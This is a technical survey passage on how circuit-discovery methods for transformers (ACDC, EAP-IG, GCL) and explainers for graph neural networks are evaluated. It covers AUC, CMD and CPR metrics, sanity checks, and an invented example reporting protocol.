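A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP blocks transform each token's vector on its own. These components communicate only through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors. Each component reads from the sum and adds its output to it, so it can read the output of any earlier component, even one many layers back.

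The nodes of the computation graph are heads and MLP blocks, and each edge is a possible path from one component's output to a later component's input. A head reads the stream separately as a query, a key and a value, so one component can have three edges to the same head. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 144 heads, has about 33,000 edges when the graph separates these inputs.

A circuit is a sparse subgraph of the computation graph that suffices to reproduce a given behaviour. The best-studied behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI), where a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test an edge by activation patching, researchers run the model on this sentence and on a corrupted version with different names. They then rerun the original sentence, replacing the value passed along the edge with the one from the corrupted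 run. If the model's preference for "Mary" weakens, the edge matters. Patching inserts only values that the component produces on real inputs, so it is less disruptive than deleting bonds from a molecule, although a mixture of values from two sentences can still be unusual.

### Circuits that people found by hand

ROC curves entered this field with Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the model's output and works backwards, patching one edge at a time. It permanently removes edge $e$ from the current circuit $H$ if

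$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $G$ is the full model and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's output is from the model's. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. Each value of $\tau$ gives one point on the ROC curve, with the edges of the known circuit as positives.

For three language tasks, researchers had worked out the known circuits by hand. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the components, and HISP, which ranks components by their gradients.

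| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring: complete a variable name in Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-than: complete a range of years with a later year | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |

Hand-found circuits describe the model, but they can be wrong. Conmy and colleagues concede that theirs probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. In the docstring task, ACDC missed three heads on the original researchers' list, two of which turned out to be irrelevant to the task. It also found a head that the researchers later added. A score based on the original list would have counted all four differences as errors.

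Conmy and colleagues left the two irrelevant heads out of their answer key, but the 37-edge circuit in the key still didn't reproduce the model's behaviour. Measured in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, the right variable name scored 0.48 higher on average than a wrong one in the full model, but 1.6 lower in the circuit. An AUC of 0.982 against this key shows that ACDC's results agree with the earlier researchers' findings, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) also uses hand-found circuits as its reference standard, though it scores nodes instead of edges.

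### Building a model around a known circuit

Researchers can avoid this problem by building the circuit first. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that reverses a list, into the weights of a transformer. It assigns each step of the program to a particular head or MLP block, so its users know the circuit exactly.

The resulting models are unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero. To make more realistic models, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train a new transformer to follow the same circuit. They assign each step of the program to a component of the new model and train it with three penalties:

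1. The model's output must match the program's output.
2. If the trainers replace the value of a program step with its value on another input, and do the same to the assigned component, both outputs must still match.
3. If they replace the value of an unassigned component in this way, the output must not change.

Gupta and colleagues added the third penalty to an older training method. Without it, unassigned components can perform part of the computation even when the first two conditions hold. They found such components in models trained with the older method, and these components affected the output much more than they should have. They trained their own main models until these passed the second and third tests on every validation example.

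In such a model, the designer's answer $D$ and the edges the model uses, $U$, are the same by construction, so a high attribution AUC is evidence of faithfulness.

However, the match between $D$ and $U$ depends on how researchers test it. An unassigned component may add the same constant to the output for every input. Swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes the constant. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero, they found that components outside the circuit affected the output. The training also intervenes on whole components, while the AUC is computed over edges, so the training is less direct evidence about each edge.

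The choice of replacement value can greatly change the AUC, even when the model and its known circuit stay the same. On Tracr's list-reversing model, ACDC had an AUC of 0.200 when Conmy and colleagues patched in values from a corrupted input, and 1.000 when they patched in zeros.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their models. ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier tests on a few tasks had not found a clear difference between them. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, a variant of edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP uses a gradient to estimate the effect of patching each edge without patching them one by one. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between two inputs.

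Plain EAP did poorly, but this may be partly due to the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to satisfy the penalties perfectly. A gradient method could therefore fail here for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary language models.

The full collection contains 86 models but far fewer distinct circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* set aside 48 of the models because their circuits were identical to those of eight other models at the level where the benchmark scores edges. Averaging over all 86 would count some circuits many times.

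### Measuring behaviour when nobody knows the circuit

Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so researchers usually score a circuit by how well it preserves behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define a circuit's faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer to the corrupted input, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, which is the model with every component patched. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit under test, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.80. This measure is close to Fid-, since it tests the circuit with everything else replaced.

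To avoid choosing one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They combine the results in two scores, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit–model distance (CMD):

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is a circuit with a share $k$ of the edges. A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0.

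CPR and CMD disagree when a circuit outperforms the full model. Some components push the model away from the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out may have a faithfulness of 1.3. The extra 0.3 improves the circuit's CPR score but worsens its CMD score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore suggests using CPR to find the components that make a model perform well, and CMD to explain its whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour.

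CMD can also penalise a method for a correct ranking. A method that ranks components by the size of their effect will correctly put a strongly harmful component near the top. Small circuits then include that component before many of the helpful ones, which lowers their faithfulness and raises CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD for this reason.

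Mueller and colleagues also trained one small transformer with a known IOI circuit and reported the attribution AUC on it. The table shows this AUC next to CMD for the same task on GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5, an ordinary language model with half a billion parameters.

| Method | AUC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
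| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Patching each edge separately gives the exact effect that EAP only estimates. This method had the best CMD on GPT-2 Small but an AUC below random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the uneven results. They ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

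Information flow routes links components whose vectors are similar, without patching anything. On the small model with a known circuit, its AUC equals that of one version of EAP-IG, but on GPT-2 Small its CMD is 14 times higher. The two scores come from different models, and a single model with a known circuit is weak evidence about any method. Still, these results give no reason to treat AUC on a small model as a substitute for CMD on a larger one.

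### A graph network that learns to find circuits

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* presents Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), which trains a GNN to find circuits. The GNN learns from transformers with known circuits, then scores the edges of transformers it has not seen. The other methods in this section start from scratch on each model.

For each edge, the GNN receives six vectors. They describe the sending component on the original and corrupted inputs, the message along the edge on both inputs, and the gradient at the receiving component, as it is and traced back to the sender. The version that did best in cross-validation turns every edge of the computation graph into a node and links two nodes if information can flow from one edge into the next. Message passing then lets each edge's score depend on the edges before and after it.

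The researchers trained GCL on 25 cases, each a transformer with its task, and tested it on 16 others. No test case had a program or circuit matching one in the training cases. GCL's median attribution AUC on the test cases was 0.946, with a quarter of the cases below about 0.84. The true circuit contains only 5.7% of the edges in the median case, so here too a high AUC can occur with a poor list of top-ranked edges. When GCL could keep no more edges than the true circuit has, its median precision was 0.534 and its median recall 0.462. That precision is about nine times the chance level, but almost half the edges GCL kept in a typical case were wrong.

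To test whether the graph structure helps, the researchers trained a version without message passing. Median AUC fell by only 0.020, to 0.926, not much more than the standard deviation between training runs (about 0.014). Precision fell by 0.153, to 0.381, and recall by 0.162, to 0.300. Someone looking only at AUC might have concluded that message passing hardly matters.

The team also adapted PGExplainer to score each edge from fixed features of the weights that connect two components. The adapted version trains a small network so that the transformer's output stays the same when low-scoring edges carry corrupted values. Training requires no known circuit, although the team used the 25 training cases to choose the settings. Each transformer needs a new network, so the method loses part of the original's speed advantage. Its median AUC was 0.950, slightly above GCL's, with a precision of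 0.500 and a recall of 0.487.

The table compares all the methods. Precision and recall are medians for circuits no larger than the true one, and average precision (AP) and CMD are means over the 16 cases.

| Method | Precision | Recall | AP | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCL | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.489 | 0.179 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.381 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 0.190 |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.553 | 0.105 |
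| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.352 | 0.138 |
| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.487 | 0.168 |

ACDC and EAP had slightly lower median AUCs than GCL but higher precision and recall. The paper doesn't claim that GCL is the best circuit finder, and these results wouldn't support that claim.

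The researchers tried 46 versions of GCL. One that cross-validation did not select reached a median AUC of 0.962 on the test cases, but reporting that version would have meant choosing a method by its test score.

### How the points on a ROC curve can change the ranking

The AUCs of 0.946 and 0.950 come from ROC curves with only ten points, one for each of MIB's circuit sizes, joined by straight lines. When the paper recomputed the curves from every distinct score, the ranking of the methods changed.

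| Method | Median AUC, all thresholds |
|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 |
| EAP | 0.960 |
| GCL | 0.945 |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.887 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.858 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.855 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.848 |

With ten points, EAP-IG ranked first, PGExplainer second and GCL third. With all thresholds, ACDC ranked first and PGExplainer fell below GCL. The apparent value of message passing also grew from 0.020 to 0.087, although cross-validation chose a different version of GCL for this evaluation.

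The change is possible because the ten sizes leave large gaps. The last two are 50% and 100% of the edges, so the curve contains no information about the order of edges in the bottom half. Suppose a graph has 110 edges, six of them in the circuit, and a method ranks five of those six first. The full AUC is 0.92 if the sixth is at rank 56 and 0.83 if it is last. The ten-point curve gives 0.88 in both cases, because joining its last two points with a straight line is equivalent to assuming that the missing edge is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottom half. PGExplainer's fall from 0.950 to 0.887 would make sense if the method ranks a few circuit edges very low.

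The paper prefers the ten-point version because that version evaluates every method at the same circuit sizes. The recomputed curves aren't fully comparable either, since ACDC and Subnetwork Probing supply at most 16 points each, while the other methods supply one for every distinct score. But the recomputed ranking agrees better with the quality of the small circuits. ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP have the three highest recomputed AUCs and also the three highest values of both precision and recall.

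The AUC also depends on how researchers join the points. Conmy and colleagues used pessimistic steps, which keep the curve flat until the next point. Suppose a method returns one circuit, with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Straight lines give an AUC of 0.70, while pessimistic steps give 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. When a stepped curve has few points, an AUC below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking is worse than chance. This may partly explain ACDC's 0.200 on the list-reversing model.

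### Preserving the behaviour without finding the edges

Subnetwork Probing on edges and GCL recover the true circuit about equally well, with AP of 0.509 and 0.489, but their CMDs are far apart, at 0.047 and 0.179. The most obvious reason is that Subnetwork Probing learns a mask that preserves the model's behaviour, while GCL learns to predict which edges belong to known circuits.

A missing edge can also reduce faithfulness much more than recall. If a circuit is a chain of ten edges and a method finds nine, recall is 0.90, but the information may never reach the output, so faithfulness could be 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports this kind of failure for EAP-IG, which ranks edges independently, so its top edges need not connect into a working circuit. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's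 circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

That gap is much wider than the one between their CMDs in the table above, 0.054 and 0.043. The models and tasks differ, and the scores also cover different ranges of circuit sizes. CMD averages the distance between circuit and model over all sizes, so sizes above 20% of the edges make up 80% of the range, while sizes up to 5%, which is close to the size of a typical true circuit, make up only about 5%. A method whose circuits recovered none of the behaviour at those small sizes and all of it at larger ones would still have a CMD of only 0.05. A low CMD is therefore good evidence that large circuits work but weak evidence about small ones. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, the three methods with the lowest CMD also have the highest recall when circuits keep 10% of the edges.

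CPR provides almost no information beyond CMD in that paper. For every method, the two scores sum to 0.999, the width of the range from 0.001 to 1 over which the researchers computed them. This can happen only if the circuits' faithfulness almost never rose above 1.

A method's CMD also depends partly on how the benchmark counts edges. When a circuit includes a node, MIB counts all of that node's outgoing edges as part of the circuit. Methods that select whole nodes therefore quickly reach the edge limit, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is why they scored poorly.

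### Redundant paths and the limits of a known circuit

Even complete knowledge of a model may not determine one correct circuit. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either one is enough for the right answer. Patching either edge alone changes nothing, so a method that tests edges separately gives both a score of zero, but patching both destroys the behaviour. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* measures the interaction between two edges by taking the effect of patching both and subtracting the effect of patching each one alone. If losing the behaviour counts as 1, the interaction here is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Separate scores for each edge cannot express this. ACDC would remove whichever edge it tests first, because the other is still enough, and then keep the second because it has become essential, so its circuit would depend on the order of the tests.

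When either of two edges alone preserves the behaviour, a circuit containing either edge or both could reasonably count as correct. If the answer key consists of both edges, a circuit with only one of them gets a recall of 0.50. A benchmark could instead list every acceptable circuit and score against the best match, as GraphXAI does for molecules with several valid answers.

The models with known circuits are also small and simple. The largest test graph in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* has 1,520 edges, compared with about 33,000 in GPT-2 Small, and each model carries out a single algorithm. Gupta and colleagues argue that their benchmark is still informative as a worst case, because a method that can't find these circuits won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Their observation about small gradients weakens this argument. So does the fact that patching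 each edge separately did worse than random on MIB's known circuit but preserved GPT-2 Small's behaviour almost perfectly.

No established method finds a unique or provably correct circuit in a real transformer, so researchers compare new methods by how well their circuits preserve the model's behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests the attribution method RelP on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and reports the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on two. These results are good evidence that RelP's circuits preserve the model's behaviour at many circuit sizes, but a different set of edges might preserve it equally well.

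## What should be reported beside the motif score?

Nobody knows in advance which edges an ordinary trained GNN uses, so a motif score needs other evidence beside it. Deletion tests, conflict graphs and baselines that ignore the model provide some. The checks in the table below require neither a known answer nor deletion. For each one, the researcher changes one thing, reruns the explainer and compares the two explanations.

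| Check | What the researcher changes | What should happen | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The input, slightly | The explanation stays nearly the same | The explanation depends on details that hardly affect the prediction |
| Consistency across runs | The explainer's random seed | The explanation stays the same | The explanation is partly chance |
| Consistency across models | The GNN's training seed | The explanation stays the same, if the new GNN uses the same evidence | A conclusion holds for only one trained GNN |
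| Sensitivity to the model | The GNN's weights, to random values | The explanation changes | The explanation doesn't depend on what the GNN learned |

### Small changes to the input

*Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2022) defines stability by comparing the explanation of a node $u$ with that of a copy $u'$, which has slightly changed features or a few rewired edges. The explanation is stable if the distance between the two is below a small threshold.

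Instability can come from the GNN as well as the explainer. For the plain gradient method, the paper proves that

$$\|\nabla f(x_{u'}) - \nabla f(x_u)\| \le \gamma\, \|x_{u'} - x_u\|,$$

where $\gamma$ grows with the GNN's weights. A GNN with large weights can respond very differently to two similar inputs, and a faithful explanation then has to change too.

An explainer can also be stable but useless. One that always highlights the edges nearest to the explained node would score almost perfectly on stability without running the GNN. It is therefore sensible to report stability, accuracy and faithfulness as separate scores, as the GraphXAI library of Agarwal and colleagues does.

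### Perfect classifiers with different explanations

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested how much GNNExplainer's results vary between equally accurate models. They trained three architectures (GCN, GAT and GIN), with one to four layers, to tell Barabási–Albert graphs from Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which links join nodes at random. Each graph had 300 nodes, and each node had four features:

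- its degree, or number of neighbours
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked
- its core number, the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ neighbours

Every model reached 100% accuracy, but feature importance varied with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient had consistently low importance. The two researchers then used randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and US airports. Accuracy was again 100%, and feature importance varied even more with the number of layers.

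They had expected degree to matter most, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed, but in most of the GCNs it didn't. This is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than it seems, because the theoretical expectation, like the planted house, is an answer chosen by a designer. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node brings three links, almost every node has a core number of 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same number of links, most nodes have a core number of 4. A GNN could separate the classes by core number alone, and a low importance for degree would then be correct.

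The variation between seeds has two possible causes, as Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge. Training may have produced GNNs that use different features, or GNNExplainer may have produced different explanations. Their experiment doesn't separate the two causes. A researcher can separate them by rerunning the explainer on one fixed GNN, then retraining the GNN while keeping the explainer's seed fixed.

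*Measuring What Matters* did the first half of this on other tasks. It scales the scores from each of two runs to a vector of length 1, written $\hat s_1$ and $\hat s_2$, and measures their similarity as

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat s_1 - \hat s_2\|_2.$$

GNNExplainer's feature scores averaged 0.96 to 0.97, which suggests that most of the variation in the random-graph study came from the trained GNNs.

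However, this measure is lenient. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.65, although the paper describes 0 as the value for completely random explanations. Suppose one run gives half the edges a score of 0.5 and the other half 0.6, and the next run swaps the halves. The similarity is 0.91, even though the higher-scored halves have no edge in common. Researchers should therefore also report the overlap between the top-ranked edges.

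Consistency doesn't prove faithfulness either. A deterministic explainer repeats its mistakes on every run. If it gives the same explanation for five GNNs, they may all use the highlighted edges, or the explainer may tend to highlight well-connected nodes whatever the GNN does.

### Explanations of a GNN with random weights

To test whether an explainer is sensitive to the model, the researcher replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and runs the explainer again. If the house still ranks first, its high rank doesn't depend on training. On Funke and colleagues' GCN, the plain gradient method found the house more precisely before training than after. The method's high precision on the trained GCN is therefore weak evidence that it detects what the GCN learned.

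A researcher should repeat the check with several sets of random weights and report the motif score and the rank correlation with the original explanation for each set. The correlation also shows whether the explanations from an explainer with a low motif score depend on the trained weights.

Failing the check doesn't prove that the explainer is wrong. If an untrained GNN's output already depends mostly on the nodes of the house, a faithful explainer should highlight them both before and after training. An explainer can also pass the check with meaningless explanations. For example, one that used the GNN's weights only to seed a random number generator would give a completely different explanation for each set of weights.

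### Can generalisation replace the answer key?

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, judge an explanation by whether it helps a new GNN. If the explanation identifies the real cause of the label, a GNN trained to rely on it should do better on graphs unlike its training graphs. Their procedure has four steps:

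1. They split the dataset into four parts by some property, such as molecular weight, train a GNN on one part and run the explainer on it.
2. They keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph, find the connected subgraph that occurs most often among them, and mark every occurrence of it as relevant.
3. They train a new GNN with a penalty for depending on the other nodes.
4. They test the new GNN and an ordinary one on the other three parts.

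The training loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c + \lambda \sum_v \Big( a_v \sum_c \nabla_v \log \hat{y}_c \Big)^2,$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to node $v$'s features, and $a_v$ is 1 for irrelevant nodes and 0 for relevant ones. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative gain in balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the classes. If the ordinary GNN scores 0.80 and the guided one 0.84, EGS is 5%.

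Zhang and colleagues used two synthetic datasets of 750 graphs each, with triangles or pentagons as motifs. They made the negative graphs by cutting one edge of every motif. They also used filtered versions of the mutagenicity data (4,592 molecules) and Fluoride-Carbonyl (1,946). The eight explainers were GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GraphMask, Integrated Gradients, saliency, Input × Gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. They trained 11,200 models across four GNN architectures.

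In the 32 main results, which all use the GAT architecture, the EGS of the ground-truth explanations ranged from 0.01% to 10.58%, with a median of about 3.5%. With GIN, guidance by the ground truth lowered performance on two parts of Fluoride-Carbonyl. If a perfect explanation typically gains only a few percent, EGS leaves little room to distinguish eight explainers.

These scores are also somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues report the best of three results for each part. If guidance had no effect and each result were equally likely to be slightly positive or negative, the best of three independent results would be positive seven times out of eight. Thirty-two positive results in a row would still be unlikely, so guidance probably helps, but by less than the scores suggest.

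On the triangle dataset, many explainers scored zero because of the second step. The most common subgraph was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. Every node then counted as relevant, the penalty disappeared, and the "guided" GNN was just an ordinary GNN. We can therefore learn little about the explainers from these zeros. On the mutagenicity data, where even two atoms and a bond can be distinctive, most explainers scored above zero, though well below the ground truth.

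EGS relies on the relation between the causal subgraph and the label staying the same in every part of the data, and on the penalty making the GNN use the marked nodes. Even if both hold, EGS doesn't measure faithfulness. Suppose the original GNN uses a shortcut that fails on heavier molecules. An explainer that correctly highlights the shortcut will lead the new GNN to use it too, and will get a low EGS. EGS is closer to a measure of plausibility that doesn't require a known answer.

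### Two frameworks from 2026

Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) propose ten measures, called AIM, in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*. Some apply to single explanations and others to the model's concepts, which are small graphs or prototypes that certain self-explainable GNNs store and compare with each input.

| Measures | What they test |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Do single explanations and the model's concepts match the known answer? |
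| I1, I2 | Does the prediction survive when the explanation stays and about half of the other nodes go, and does it change when the explanation goes? |
| I3, I4 | Does the explanation survive small changes to features or edges outside it? |
| I5 | Do repeated explanations overlap? |
| M1, M2 | Do explanations change when someone alters the model's concepts? |
| M3 | Do the concepts duplicate one another? |

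AIM's main purpose is to compare different models. Most fidelity measures use changes in a model's logits or probabilities, and Proszewska and Siddharth argue that these changes are unreliable across models because the models' outputs differ in scale. Suppose the logits for two classes differ by 2 in one GNN and by 20 in another. If removing the explanation halves both gaps, they shrink by 1 and 10, although the explanation matters equally to both GNNs. AIM avoids this problem by checking only whether the predicted label changes. But labels change more easily in a GNN whose predictions are close to its decision boundary, so its explanations can look more necessary without being any better.

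The choice of threshold is a larger weakness. AIM turns importance scores into a subgraph using whichever of nine thresholds gives the best agreement with the known answer. When there is no known answer, it picks the threshold that maximises the sum of I1 and I2. The measures used to choose the threshold are therefore best-case values. On BA-2motifs, raising the threshold by one step lowered A1 for the paper's own model, XGKN, from 0.50 to 0.38. The paper reports no significant difference between thresholds, but its published means and standard deviations over ten splits imply a p-value below 0.01 for this drop.

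Even with a favourable threshold, GIN's explanations on BA-2motifs had an A1 of only 0.51, although its classification accuracy was 99.6%. Explanations that matched every house and missed every ring would also average about 0.5, so A1 would be easier to interpret if the paper gave it for each class.

M1 and M2 are a mild version of the random-weights check. Most of the models did poorly on them because altering the concepts barely changed the explanations. Proszewska and Siddharth take this as a sign that the models may not use their concepts effectively, but the explainer could also be the cause. These measures don't apply to ordinary networks such as GIN, which have no stored concepts to alter.

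*Measuring What Matters* instead compares explainers when no known answer exists. It measures repeatability, running time, and the number of changes, made in the explainer's order, needed to change the prediction. The changes are edge deletions or, for features, substitutions from differently classified examples. The fourth measure, pertinence, is the share of steps at which these changes lower the GNN's output more than the same number of changes made in random order. The study generated about two million explanations with eight explainers. The table gives averages for node classification.

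| Explainer | Repeatability, edges | Pertinence, edges | Pertinence, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Deconvolution | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| GraphMask | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Repeatability is a poor guide to faithfulness. Saliency gives the same result on every run, but its feature ranking is only a little better than a random order. GNNExplainer ranks features far better, even though its results vary between runs.

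Part of saliency's weakness probably comes from ignoring the gradient's sign. For an edge with a weight of 1, Input × Gradient equals the gradient, while saliency is normally the gradient's absolute value. Saliency can therefore rank an edge highly even if deleting it would raise the output, which counts as a failure under pertinence.

The paper recommends rejecting explanations with a pertinence below 0.5, which it treats as the chance level. But pertinence counts ties as failures, so a worthless ranking would score about 0.25 if the two orders lowered the output equally at half of the steps. Counting each tie as half a success, as attribution AUC does, would restore the chance level to 0.5. Edge pertinence also shares the problem of unfamiliar graphs with other deletion tests. The comparison leaves out PGExplainer and SubgraphX, which didn't meet its selection criteria, and the software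 is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily repeat the study.

Neither framework tests ordinary GNNs with random weights or checks whether they use a shortcut, so the protocol below adds both checks.

### A reporting protocol on an invented benchmark

Suppose each graph in a benchmark has 60 edges and contains either a house or a ring. In the training data, houses always come with one type of base graph and rings with another. Explainers A and B explain the same GNN, and the researchers score them on house graphs that the GNN classifies correctly. A gets a much higher motif score than B. Each step in the table tests an alternative interpretation of that result. All the numbers are invented.

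| Step | Result | Reading under test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classification accuracy | 98% | B scores low because the GNN hasn't learned the task |
| 2. AUC and AP (chance: 0.50 and 0.16) | A: 0.95 and 0.74; B: 0.66 and 0.27 | A's AUC is high only because most comparisons are easy |
| 3. Best baseline that ignores the GNN | AUC 0.71, AP 0.30 | A scores high because the house is easy to guess |
| 4. AUC with random weights, mean of ten draws | A: 0.57; B: 0.65 | A finds the house whatever the GNN has learned |
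| 5. Conflict graphs | The GNN follows the house on 92%; control edits change 3% of predictions | The GNN uses the base graph, so the house is the wrong answer |
| 6. Top ten edges rejected by EST | A: 14%; B: 78%; random edges: 85% | A's edges aren't enough for the prediction |
| 7. Overlap of top ten edges after a rerun and after a small edit | A: 0.84 and 0.80; B: 1.00 and 0.93 | A's score is the luck of one run |
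| 8. Four retrained GNNs | Three follow the house on at least 90% of conflict graphs (A's AUC: 0.93, 0.95, 0.96); one follows it on 35% (A's AUC: 0.70) | The result holds for only one trained GNN |

Explainer A's high score holds up in every test. Its top-ranked edges are good, it clearly beats the baseline, and its AUC falls almost to chance when the weights are random. EST rejects 14% of its explanations. These rejections may be false alarms caused by strange graphs, or the explanations may leave out something the GNN's prediction depends on.

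Explainer B does no better than the baseline. The GNN's prediction matches the house motif on 92% of conflict graphs, so we can attribute B's low score to the explainer rather than the GNN. B's perfect repeatability is no advantage here, because B makes the same mistakes on every run.

The researchers can conclude that in four of the five trained GNNs, A usually highlights edges the GNN relies on, and that B doesn't in the one GNN where they tested it. The remaining GNN relies mostly on the base graph, so the motif score can't be used to judge an explainer there. Reporting only A's mean AUC over all five, 0.90, would make A look slightly less accurate and hide that one GNN had learned something else.
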